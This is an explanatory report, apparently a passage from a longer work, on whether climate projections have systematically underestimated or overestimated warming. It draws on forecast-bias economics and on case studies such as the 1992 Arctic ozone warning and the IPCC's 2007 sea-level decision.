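# Did early climate models underestimate warming? Testing scientific forecasts for a conservative bias

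## What a warming projection says and what "too conservative" can mean

A climate projection is an estimate of how the climate will change if greenhouse gas emissions follow a stated path. Scientists have published projections of global warming since about 1970. The best-known ones appear in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Researchers can now compare the older projections with decades of measurements, and the comparison is relevant to a long-running argument about whether climate scientists skew their projections.

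One side says climate projections exaggerate warming. In the World Climate Declaration, quoted by Lewis (2023), the sceptical group Clintel says the world has warmed "significantly less than predicted" by the IPCC. In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, but McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, in *Factcheck* (2026), found no such admission. Five scientists chosen by the US energy secretary focused instead on the consequences of warming. In a July 2025 report for the Department of Energy, they concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears "less damaging economically than commonly believed". Temperature records can't settle that last claim because it concerns economic harm rather than the amount of warming.

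The opposite accusation comes partly from academics. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argue that scientists lean toward the less alarming answer, a tendency they call erring on the side of least drama. The journalist Eugene Linden made the accusation more bluntly in the *New York Times*. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, replied that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. The accusation continues in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Our Climate Projections Miss (Some Assembly Required)* (2026), which describes a climate problem "different, and worse, than we have recognized".

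The two camps disagree about the direction of an error, and that direction can be measured. If scientists exaggerate warming, their old projections should on average be higher than the temperatures later recorded, and if they understate it, the projections should be lower. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared models published as early as 1970 with what followed. This test is harder than it sounds because a projection has several parts that can be wrong independently, and people who call one "too conservative" often mean different things.

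### From emissions to degrees

A climate projection is the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions or concentrations. JRC's *Climate projection*, from the European Commission's research centre, reproduces this definition from the IPCC. CPUC's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, from California's utilities regulator, uses the IPCC's wording for a climate forecast, or prediction, which starts from the climate's present state and tries to estimate what it will actually do, typically over the coming months or years. Because a projection depends on its scenario, it fails only if the world closely followed that scenario and the warming still differed from what was projected.

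Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* as "plausible alternative descriptions of how the future may develop". Their team designed the newest set and declined to assign probabilities to the scenarios, because doing so takes judgments that researchers do not widely share. Each scenario specifies emissions year by year. The emissions raise the concentration of gases in the air, which changes the Earth's energy budget. This change is called forcing and is measured in watts per square metre. The older scenario names include the forcing. RCP8.5, the target of Trump's post, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. McSweeney and colleagues point out that some readers mistake the number for degrees. A climate model is needed to calculate the warming that the forcing causes.

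The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) coordinates most of the modelling. Dozens of centres run the same scenarios so that researchers can compare the results. The IPCC runs no models itself. It published assessments in 1990, 1995–96, 2001, 2007, 2013–14 and 2021–23, and the last three drew on successive generations of models, CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. Modellers began the CMIP7 runs in 2026 for a seventh assessment. Governments have yet to agree when it will appear, and in December 2026 they postponed the decision again, until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

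The warming from a given forcing depends on how long one waits. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the warming from doubled carbon dioxide once the oceans have fully adjusted. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was 3 °C. The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the moment of doubling, after carbon dioxide has risen by 1% a year for about 70 years. The IPCC's best estimate of TCR is 1.8 °C, as listed in the online compendium *Climate Sensitivity and Feedbacks*.

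The formula shows why ECS and TCR differ. F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, roughly 4 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat the planet sheds to space for each degree it warms. Warming stops once this extra loss balances the forcing, so ECS = F ÷ λ. Until then, the deep ocean also absorbs heat, at a rate κ of about 0.7 watts per square metre per degree, so TCR ≈ F ÷ (λ + κ). An ECS of 3 °C implies a λ of about 1.33, which gives a TCR of 4 ÷ 2.03, or just under 2 °C. This is close enough to the IPCC's figure for such a rough calculation.

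For projections a few decades long, TCR is the more useful of the two. Suppose a scenario has forcing rise by 1 watt per square metre over 25 years. Then

warming ≈ forcing rise × (TCR ÷ F) = 1 × (1.8 ÷ 4) = 0.45 °C.

Using ECS in the same calculation would give 0.75 °C. Most of the difference is warming that has not yet appeared at the surface.

The real climate also fluctuates without any change in forcing. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* (2023) separates changes caused by external forcings from those that come from the climate's own internal dynamics, which are called internal variability. During El Niño, for example, warm water spreads across the tropical Pacific and raises the global average temperature for a year or so.

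### Three ways to come out too low

Measured warming over the 25 years might turn out to be 0.60 °C instead of the projected 0.45 °C. One possible reason is that the scenario was too low, because forcing actually rose by 1.33 watts per square metre, and the model would have projected 0.60 °C with that input. Another is that the model responded too weakly, and the true TCR is 2.4 °C. A third is that the scenario and model were both fine, but the period ended in a run of El Niño years that added 0.15 °C.

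All three can produce the same gap between projected and observed warming, but only the weak response is a mistake about how the climate works. Emissions depend on economies and politics, which climate physicists have no special expertise in predicting, and internal variability may reverse within a few years. Hausfather and colleagues therefore compare models with observations twice, first on warming alone and then on warming per unit of forcing, which they express as the implied transient climate response (TCR).

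Errors can also cancel. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of that study, describes two early projections in Gavin (2019), *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* Mitchell's 1970 projection got the temperature rise about right because the response was too strong and the forcing too small, so it looks excellent if only temperatures are compared. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 calculation produced a much too weak response, mainly because it left out an adjustment in the stratosphere and the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider pointed out the problem in 1975 and published a far more accurate version with a colleague in 1981. The technical omissions are enough to explain the weak response without assuming that the scientists were timid.

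It is hard to tell exactly how much of a mismatch between projected and observed warming comes from the scenario and how much from the model, because nobody measures total forcing directly and the part due to aerosols, the fine particles that mostly cool the planet, remains uncertain. If aerosols cooled the planet more than researchers think, total forcing rose less than estimated and the climate responded to it more strongly. The mismatch may also come from errors in the measurements or the comparison, as RealClimate (2013), a blog by climate scientists, points out. For example, researchers can easily end up comparing a model's air temperatures with a record that uses sea surface temperatures.

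Both camps have confused emissions scenarios with how strongly models respond to emissions. Trump attacked RCP8.5, a scenario designed as a high-end case with no climate policy. Emissions roughly tracked it until the early 2010s and then flattened, so a world cooler than RCP8.5 implies would be little evidence that models respond too strongly. Brysse and colleagues make a similar mistake in the other direction when they count the fast growth of carbon dioxide emissions in the 2000s as part of the pattern of underestimation, though they concede that the scenarios were perhaps never meant to be reliable over so short a time. That growth was not evidence that climate models underestimate the warming emissions cause.

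### Error, bias and calibration

In this report, forecast error is the projection minus the observation. In the example, the error is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 °C, and the negative sign means the projection underestimated the change. For things that shrink, such as Arctic sea ice, the error is the projected loss minus the observed loss, so a negative error still means an underestimate.

A single error is little evidence of bias, which is the average error over many forecasts. Random error is the scatter around that average. Suppose one forecaster's four errors are −0.15, +0.10, −0.05 and +0.10 °C, and another's are −0.12, −0.08, −0.10 and −0.10 °C. Both miss by 0.10 °C on average. The first has no bias, because the errors cancel. The second has a bias of −0.10 °C, which a reader who knew the record could correct by adding 0.10 °C to each forecast. But the reader couldn't infer the cause from the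 bias alone, because either fear of ridicule or a missing term in an equation could produce the second record.

Projections usually come with ranges, which should be calibrated, meaning that events given a 90% chance should happen about 90% of the time. In the IPCC's fixed vocabulary, which it calls "calibrated language", "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. In the IPCC's 2021 summary of climate sensitivity, a very likely range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves a 5% chance that the true value is above the range.

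McSweeney and colleagues quote the warming that the IPCC projected for the end of this century under its highest scenarios. In 2013 the IPCC projected 4.3 °C, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4 °C. In 2021 it projected 4.4 °C for the successor scenario, with a very likely range of 3.3 to 5.7 °C. The two ranges are almost equally wide, but the change from "likely" to "very likely" means that the IPCC was much more confident in the later one.

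### Four meanings of "conservative"

Brysse and colleagues define caution as erring on the side of the less alarming prediction. That definition covers at least four kinds of behaviour, and a forecaster can show one without the others.

The simplest meaning of "too conservative" is that the central estimate is too low. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that for many scenarios scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". If he is right, the errors (projected minus observed warming) should tend to be negative. A wide enough range around a low central estimate can still contain the true value as often as promised.

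A forecaster may instead get the central estimate right but make the upper part of the range too narrow. For the new High scenario, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, with a 5–95% range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C. The range extends 0.7 °C below the central estimate and 1.1 °C above it. If a committee kept the 3.3 °C but ended the range at 3.8 °C, its central estimate would be as good as before, but anyone building a sea wall would have too little warning of the bad cases. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, made roughly this complaint to Brysse and colleagues.

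The design of an experiment can also make the range of projections narrow. Until the current generation, CMIP scenarios used the same carbon dioxide concentrations for every model, so the range left out uncertainty about how much carbon land and oceans will absorb or release as they warm. Most CMIP7 runs will start from emissions instead, and Van Vuuren and colleagues expect this may widen the spread. The narrower spread in older runs reflected a known simplification, whether or not scientists were also too cautious.

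"Too conservative" can also mean refusing to give a number without strong evidence. The standard case is the IPCC's 2007 report. The scientists who wrote it no longer trusted their ice-sheet models, because parts of West Antarctica were changing much faster than the models indicated. They left any rapid future speed-up of the ice out of their estimate and published a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat. Several of them later said that this was the best judgment possible with the information they had. Brysse and colleagues suggest that giving no estimate at all might be "the ultimate version of under-prediction". That seems too hasty, because a missing number has no error to compute and cannot be included in an average. But if readers overlook the caveat and take 0.59 metres for the worst case, the omission has the same effect on them as an upper range that is too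 narrow, even if every published figure was sound. The omission does not count against the report's temperature projections, which rest on separate calculations.

The last meaning is slow revision. The climate scientist James Hansen complains of "gradualism" in the response to new evidence, and Brysse and colleagues take up the point. If an estimate moves from 2 to 3 in small steps when the evidence already supports 3, it is too low until it reaches 3. When the evidence moves toward less warming, the same habit leaves the published figure too high. High-end scenarios are only a loose parallel, because nobody meant them as best guesses. Hausfather ran the top scenario of each generation through one simple climate model and got 4.6 °C in 2100 for CMIP3, 4.9 °C for CMIP5 and 4.6 °C for CMIP6. Emissions fell behind that path in the 2010s, but the top of the range came down only in 2026, to 3.3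 °C.

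## How incentives could push forecasts in one direction

A scientist who expects 0.20 °C of warming per decade might still publish a lower number. If her figure turns out too high, critics may accuse her of alarmism, whereas an equally large underestimate may attract little comment. Economists call this asymmetric loss, where "loss" means the harm an error does to the person who makes it. She can reduce her expected loss by publishing a figure somewhat below her own central estimate, which is called shading.

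A forecaster can understand the climate correctly and still shade her forecast up or down. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, point out that almost all tests of forecasts assume a penalty that rises with the square of the error, equally in both directions. Under that penalty, a forecaster should publish the mean of her beliefs, and her errors should average zero. If the penalty takes another form, the best forecast may well be biased.

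### How far to shade

In the simplest case, costs are proportional to the size of the error, but each hundredth of a degree of overstatement costs c times as much as a hundredth of understatement. Let f be the published figure and F(f) the probability, in the forecaster's own judgment, that warming will turn out below f. Now suppose she raises f slightly. With probability F(f) the figure was already too high, and the change costs her c per unit. With probability 1 − F(f) it was too low, and the change saves her 1 per unit. She should stop where the two balance:

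c × F(f) = 1 − F(f), so F(f) = 1 ÷ (1 + c).

The best figure is therefore the 1/(1 + c) quantile of her beliefs. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) derives this result for beliefs of any shape. She publishes her median if c is 1 and her 25th percentile if c is 3. If her beliefs are normally distributed around 0.20 °C per decade with a standard deviation of 0.05, her 25th percentile is 0.20 − 0.674 × 0.05, or about 0.166. She thinks there is a 75% chance that warming will exceed this published figure. Over many such forecasts, she would be too low by an average of about 0.034 °C per decade.

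Costs may also rise faster than the error. A small overstatement might go unnoticed while a large one damages a career. Economists often represent this with linex loss, which grows exponentially on one side and roughly linearly on the other. With e as the forecast error (projection minus observation), the cost is exp(ae) − ae − 1, and a positive a makes overstating the more expensive mistake. If beliefs are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value of exp(ae) is exp(a(f − μ) + a²σ²/2). The expected cost is lowest where its slope with respect to f is zero:

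a × exp(a(f − μ) + a²σ²/2) − a = 0, so f = μ − aσ²/2.

Setting a to about 27 gives the same 0.166 as before. The penalty for overstating warming by 0.05 °C per decade is then about two and a half times the penalty for understating it by the same amount. For errors of 0.10 °C per decade, the ratio is about six.

The two kinds of cost give different results once the forecaster's uncertainty changes. In each row below, her central estimate is still 0.20.

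| Standard deviation of beliefs (°C per decade) | Best figure, linear costs (c = 3) | Best figure, linex costs (a = 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.183 | 0.192 |
| 0.05 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.065 |

Doubling the uncertainty doubles the shading under linear loss and quadruples it under linex loss. Researchers can therefore test whether asymmetric loss explains a conservative bias. If it does, the shortfall should be largest for the quantities scientists understood least, and it should shrink as their knowledge improves. The test isn't decisive, because models of poorly understood processes are also the most likely to leave something out.

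Some economic forecasters may shade their predictions downward. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) studied 108 people who had each answered at least 20 rounds of a quarterly survey of professional forecasters. For 90 of them, the average forecast of growth in US output, measured in current prices, was too low. Nearly 30% of the forecasters failed a test that rational forecasters should fail only 5% of the time if they consider overprediction and underprediction equally bad. When the economists allowed one error to be worse than the other, the failure rate fell to about 5%. Treating overprediction as modestly worse was enough to explain the results.

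That is suggestive, but a model with an adjustable penalty for errors will naturally fit biased errors better than one without. The forecasters also faced the same economy, so one run of unexpected growth or inflation could have made most of their forecasts too low. Elliott and colleagues caution that their tests are weak for records this short. It is also difficult to use a forecaster's errors to estimate the penalties she attaches to them.

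Forecasts can also be low on average because of an honest choice about which statistic to report. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, notes that people who ask for a "best prediction" rarely say whether they want the mean, the median or something else. The choice matters when outcomes have a long upper tail. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, the median was less than half the mean. A "pessimist" who forecast the same tiny number every day had a slightly lower average absolute error than a statistician who knew the true process and reported the mean.

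Warming has a milder version of the same asymmetry. Hausfather's range for the new High scenario extends further above his central estimate than below it. A scientist who reports the median of such a distribution will be too high about as often as too low, but will be slightly too low on average because the underestimates miss by more. This would happen even if overestimates and underestimates had equally bad consequences for the scientist.

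### Reputation, herding and publicity

How much a wrong forecast hurts a forecaster may also depend on what others predicted. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled managers who want future employers to think they are capable. Under certain conditions, these managers copy one another's investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding* that capable managers tend to agree because they have information about the same truth, while poor managers have only unrelated noise. Agreeing with the others therefore makes a manager look capable, and if the investment fails, they share the blame. In a comment on the model, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding can occur even if capable managers' information is no more alike than anyone else's, so it may be possible in more settings than the original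 argument implied.

Suppose climate scientists herd toward a consensus of 0.20 °C of warming per decade. A researcher whose own analysis gives 0.26 might publish 0.22, and one whose analysis gives 0.14 might publish 0.18. Herding narrows the spread of forecasts, but it does not determine the direction of the average error. If the original consensus was wrong, herding helps keep forecasts wrong in the same direction. It also makes agreement between forecasts weaker evidence, since ten forecasts copied from an eleventh add little to it.

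*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that forecasters may stay close to the prevailing view even without colleagues to copy. Suppose public knowledge points to warming of 0.20 °C per decade, a forecaster's private data point to 0.30, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is the midpoint, 0.25. Readers who trust her can infer that her data showed 0.30, and they will later judge her by how close that figure was to the actual warming. But she expects the actual warming to be about 0.25, so she would like readers to believe that her data showed 0.25. She therefore publishes 0.225, the midpoint of 0.20 and 0.25, because an honest forecaster with such data would have published that.

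In general, if her data should get a weight of w, she gives them only w². This moves her forecast toward what people already believe, whether her data are above or below it. If her data had pointed to 0.10, the honest forecast would have been 0.15 and the strategic one 0.175, which is more alarming. Shading under asymmetric loss grows with uncertainty, but this kind of caution disappears when public knowledge is so vague that there is no prevailing view to stay close to.

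In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory implies, but the results also showed two patterns that standard theory does not predict.

Some incentives reward bold forecasts. People with better data depart further from the prevailing view, so a forecaster who knows she is unusually good may exaggerate to show it. Contests can also encourage exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a large number of forecasters competing for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest. Most entries cluster near 0.20, so anyone who wins with a forecast far from that value shares the prize with fewer people. In the example above, a forecaster whose honest forecast is 0.25 does best by entering about 0.262. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite research on forecast errors that fits the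 contest better than the cautious model, since unusually high forecasts tended to be too high.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose employers pay them both for accuracy and for the publicity that comes from getting the number exactly right. Forecasters who choose the same winning number split that publicity. If only publicity counts, the share of forecasters predicting each outcome matches its probability, so about ten out of 100 would predict an outcome that everyone agrees has a 10% chance. Many forecasts are then deliberately biased, but the average forecast is unbiased if high and low outcomes are equally likely.

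Laster and colleagues compared their theory with US growth forecasts from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mainly advise their own managers, differed by 0.37 points. However, the independents' forecasts were not systematically higher or lower than the consensus. The economists also describe a "Rolodex hypothesis", in which some forecasters become known as permanent optimists or pessimists because journalists call them whenever they want an extreme view. That would give an individual forecaster a lasting bias, but it would not require pessimists to outnumber optimists.

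Honest forecasts can also look too cautious in hindsight. If warming in the example turns out to be 0.30 °C per decade, honest forecasters whose data centred on that value will still have published 0.25 on average, because they gave reasonable weight to earlier knowledge. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often mistakes this pattern for herding. Because there is only one global temperature record, most early forecasts will be too low at the same time if warming exceeds what scientists had good reason to expect.

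### False alarms and missed warnings

Scientists also have to decide whether an effect is well enough established to include in a projection. They can mistakenly accept an effect that isn't real (a type I error, or false alarm) or reject one that is (a type II error, or missed warning). Under the usual 5% standard, researchers accept an effect only if evidence as strong as theirs would appear less than 5% of the time when no effect exists. A stricter standard prevents more false alarms but causes more missed warnings, unless scientists also collect better data.

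A high standard of proof makes sense in basic research. A careless false alarm can make other scientists waste time disproving a fluke, as *Rethinking the Threats to Scientific Balance in Contexts of Litigation and Regulation* explains. But when people must decide about a real hazard, wrongly assuming safety may be the worse mistake. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that the burden of proof leaves science prone to "missing causes and effects that are really there". Error Statistics' *Significance Levels are Made a Whipping Boy on Climate Change Evidence* (2015) quotes her alongside a critic's response. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) compares climate decisions with those early in the coronavirus pandemic, when governments had to act on incomplete evidence.

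A high standard of proof can make a projection too low if scientists replace an unproven effect with zero. Suppose a melting process will add 0.15 metres to sea level, and each research team can estimate it with a standard error of 0.10 metres. To pass the 5% significance test, a team needs an estimate of at least 0.196 metres. About 32% of teams would get one, and their estimates would average 0.26 metres, well above the true value. If the other 68% enter zero, the average across all teams is about 0.08 metres, a little over half the real effect, even though every team followed a respectable rule.

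Demanding strong proof can also make a projection too high, because it can lead scientists to set to zero an unproven effect that would cool the planet or slow sea-level rise. Whether the whole projection comes out too low therefore depends on which effects they leave out. The climatologist Judith Curry (2018) calls an overestimate of sea-level rise a type I error and an underestimate a type II error. She adds that both remain potential errors until the century is over, though critics can already examine the reasoning behind a projection.

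William Anderegg and colleagues compared two apparent errors in the IPCC's 2007 reports, according to *Errors in Climate Science May Hide Real Risks* (2014), a summary from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado. One was a missed warning, the low range for sea-level rise. Only about 30% of media reports mentioned the caveat about the ice sheets, so most audiences received that range as if it were complete. The other was a false alarm, an overstatement of how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. Anderegg concluded that climate science "likely understates these risks" in many crucial areas.

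The public reaction to the glacier claim shows the harm an overstatement can do. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) reports that the IPCC conceded that the claim was largely unsubstantiated and came from news reports instead of peer-reviewed research. Insurance Journal (2010) described how climate sceptics then used the admission to attack the report's other conclusions. This looks like a c greater than 1, but the two cases are hard to compare because the glacier claim was a plain mistake, whereas the IPCC had disclosed the sea-level omission. The IPCC also published the glacier claim, so fear of raising a false alarm did not prevent this one.

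False alarms can also hurt the people who rely on projections. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2024), in *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science*, warn that planners who accept a striking new result too early may build the wrong defences and then face "whiplash" when later research revises the result. They want claims to meet a threshold of confidence before planners act on them. The appropriate threshold depends partly on values, according to *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*. It gives the example of ordering a city to evacuate before a storm, where a needless evacuation and a missed one both do harm, and meteorology alone can't determine how to weigh those harms.

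### Reasons to exaggerate

The same formula for shading implies that a wish to prompt action could raise a projection, just as fear of ridicule could lower one. A scientist who fears that governments will do too little may regard an understated projection as the worse mistake. If she considers understating three times as bad as overstating, c is 1/3, and her best figure is the 75th percentile of her beliefs. In the original example, that is 0.234 °C per decade instead of 0.166.

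Ottaviani and Sørensen exclude from their main model "partisan" forecasters, who care about the decisions people make after reading a forecast. Laster and colleagues cite signs of such bias in work by Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange-rate forecasters tended to predict movements that would benefit their employers. Laster and colleagues found little support for a similar pattern in growth forecasts, though they admit that their industry categories may have been too crude to reveal one.

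Sceptics often argue that climate scientists exaggerate to attract grants. The incentive is plausible, since governments tend to spend more on problems that look serious. But governments also fund research because they don't yet know the answer, so a scientist seeking money could emphasise uncertainty without raising the central estimate. Scientists might also exaggerate to get attention, particularly those who speak to the press. Attention may matter less to the many scientists who write an IPCC chapter together, because they would share the credit for a bold prediction but could all suffer from a conspicuous mistake. Climate scientists' own accounts of their caution are better evidence of the pressures they feel than any of these arguments about incentives.

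### When readers can correct for a bias

Shading doesn't have to mislead readers who understand it. If they know that c is 3 and that the forecaster's standard deviation is 0.05, they can add 0.034 to the published 0.166 and recover her estimate of 0.20. Readers can similarly undo the exaggeration in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, because each published figure corresponds to exactly one set of private data. Once readers make this adjustment, a single forecaster can't easily go back to publishing her actual estimate, because they would take 0.20 to mean 0.234.

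But the correction has to change with the forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose readers have learned to add 0.034, but better data have since reduced her standard deviation to 0.02. Under linear costs she now shades by only 0.013, so their corrected figure is about 0.02 too high, a larger error than the 0.013 they were trying to correct. Christoffersen and Diebold similarly find that when uncertainty is unusually low, forecasters who shade by a fixed average amount can do worse than if they didn't shade at all.

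No correction can restore information that a forecaster never published. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of cautious forecasting, readers eventually realize that forecasters are shading their forecasts. Forecasters can then credibly convey only coarser information, such as whether they expect a high or a low outcome. These forecasts are unbiased but less precise. Information is lost in a similar way when scientists enter zero for an unproven effect, because readers can't tell whether the scientists thought the effect was negligible or large but uncertain. Even if the scientists publish a caveat, readers learn only that something is missing, not how much to add.

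Readers also need to know the direction of the bias, and theory allows either one. The direction depends on whether c is above or below 1 for the scientists in question, which is an empirical question. Correcting in the wrong direction increases the error. A reader who assumes timidity and adds 0.034 to an exaggerated 0.234 gets 0.268, which is twice as far from the forecaster's real estimate of 0.2 as the published figure was.

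## What interviews and documents show about caution in climate assessments

Interviews are one way to find out whether scientists fear overstating a danger more than understating it. Between 2008 and 2011, Keynyn Brysse interviewed researchers who had studied the ozone layer, and Jessica O'Reilly interviewed others who had studied the West Antarctic ice sheet. Some of these researchers had helped write official assessments. The interviews are the main new evidence in the 2013 article in which Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists err on the side of least drama.

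### Culture as a cause

The hypothesis is that scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for an undramatic one. Brysse and colleagues attribute this mostly to professional culture. Scientists prize restraint and detachment, and a forecast of several metres of sea-level rise provokes emotions that seem out of place in a scientific paper. Anyone who publishes such a forecast also risks looking unreliable to colleagues. Political attacks encourage caution too, but even a scientist willing to defy outside critics may feel that the lower figure is more respectable.

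Brysse and colleagues start from four earlier evaluations of IPCC projections, including those by Rahmstorf and colleagues (2007) and Pielke (2008), and conclude that most projections were about right or too low. The evaluations share much of their data, so they amount to fewer than four separate tests. The article also reports exceptions from these evaluations. In 1990, for example, the IPCC projected more warming and sea-level rise than occurred.

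The economist Ross Garnaut had offered a different explanation, that climate scientists dislike straying far from what their colleagues think. Brysse and colleagues answer that this would produce both overestimates and underestimates, whereas the errors they reviewed were mostly underestimates. This doesn't rule out Garnaut's explanation, because forecasters who stay close to a mistaken consensus all err in the same direction. It would also be circular to prefer the least-drama hypothesis because of the record of underestimates and then use the same record to confirm it.

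Brysse and colleagues cite a non-political dispute as independent support. In the 1980s, many palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. Dale Russell, a palaeontologist involved in the debate, explained that a typical colleague would favour a hypothesis that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". So drama can apparently put scientists off even when no industry is pressing them. But the meteorite hypothesis was new as well as dramatic, and scientists tend to resist new ideas of any kind. That resistance would also make them slow to accept evidence that warming will be surprisingly small.

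### The ozone warning of 1992

In January 1992 a NASA research campaign found very high levels of chlorine monoxide in the Arctic stratosphere. The compound is a sign that severe ozone loss is possible once sunlight returns in spring. The loss also depends on cloud particles that form only in extreme cold and provide surfaces for some key reactions. On 3 February NASA warned that an ozone hole like the Antarctic one could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the particles did not form, and no hole appeared.

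The warning rested on sound chemistry, but the press treated it as a scandal. An editorial in the *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf to serve its "ideological environmentalism", and the *Wall Street Journal* called the episode another blow to the agency's credibility. Melvyn Shapiro, a scientist at another federal agency, implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too undramatic. Nineteen years after the warning, following an unusually long cold spell, an ozone hole comparable to some Antarctic ones opened over the Arctic.

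This is good evidence of asymmetric loss, because the people harmed by a false alarm said they would behave differently. But the spokesman was talking about press releases. Brysse and colleagues don't show that NASA's later ozone forecasts were too low, and the only forecast error in the story is an overestimate.

Some of the ozone researchers drew the connection to climate themselves. Jonathan Shanklin, who believed that scientists' best guesses were worse than the published ones, said that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle". Neil Harris recalled that industry critics "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, the lead author of the 1995 IPCC chapter that attributed global warming to human activity. Harris thought that seeing this had made later authors much more cautious. But he was describing other people's motives, and neither he nor Shanklin gave a figure that he would have published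 instead.

### The ice-sheet decision of 2007

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, sea level could rise by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. In 2001 the IPCC judged the ice sheet stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might shrink after that. New observations then cast doubt on the models.

According to Brysse and colleagues, the 2007 report had at least four options. It could use the models anyway and explain their faults, gather rough estimates from simpler methods and discuss how credible each one was, or publish a total without the uncertain part and label it a probable lower bound. It took the fourth option, which was to calculate what was understood and hold the rest constant. It added up the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces, and a small amount for ice that was already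 flowing into the sea at an increased rate, which gave the range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres.

Three of the scientists involved, Richard Alley, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon, defended this in interviews as the best judgment possible at the time. Alley had been blunter in 2007. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen 2007) quotes him as saying that many people wanted to extrapolate but "we dug our heels in at the IPCC" because the authors didn't know enough to give an answer. The simpler estimates were new and had not yet passed peer review, although the writing team had seen some of the methods and results. Some early evidence also favoured waiting, since a Greenland glacier that had sped up soon slowed down again. Hansen thought the slowdown was no more informative than a cold snap is about global warming.

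O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, studied the decision more closely, using interviews and IPCC documents to trace how the earlier consensus broke down. They found that new data were the main reason, but that new writing teams and a new chapter structure made the uncertainty harder to handle. None of the people they interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The IPCC's procedures evidently allowed a team to publish its disagreement, because other teams in the same assessment published wide ranges when they disagreed. The team responsible for climate sensitivity did so, as did the separate working group on climate impacts when it discussed the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise.

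Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, read the same study and saw no "shenanigans" by the scientists. She criticized the 2001 report as overconfident and the 2007 report for not explaining why the IPCC had changed its view. She would have preferred the full range of plausible scenarios, including back-of-the-envelope ones. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest much the same remedy, although Curry and Oreskes agree on little else about the IPCC.

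Oppenheimer and three colleagues had already criticised the decision in *Science* in 2007, arguing that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk of a large rise. In a reply, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), Solomon and other IPCC authors accused them of "several misleading statements" and pointed to the written warnings in the report's summary. The summary does contain such warnings, including one, quoted by RealClimate, that Antarctica could lose ice overall if the flow into the sea outweighs the extra snowfall. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues countered in *Response* (2008) that people notice numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications, and that the 59 centimetre figure was already circulating without them.

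Oppenheimer and his colleagues have the stronger argument on that point. Hansen noted numerous media reports that the IPCC had reduced its sea-level predictions, but this failure of communication doesn't explain why the IPCC authors left the number out. Brysse and colleagues are right that the choice was "inherently less alarming than the available alternatives", but authors who simply didn't know how fast the ice would move could have made the same choice as authors who were afraid of looking alarmist.

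A better clue would be how the authors treated uncertain processes that slow the rise. They counted heavier Antarctic snowfall, which takes water out of the sea, but models could calculate snowfall and couldn't reliably calculate the flow of ice. In this case, including only what models can calculate meant counting a process that lowers the total and leaving out one that could raise it a great deal, even though the rule itself appears neutral.

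### Hansen's complaint

James Hansen, then a climate modeller at NASA, had reason to suspect that colleagues were holding back their concerns. In a court case over car emissions, he said that the sea was likely to rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The car manufacturers' lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't, though he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in conversations and emails with relevant scientists.

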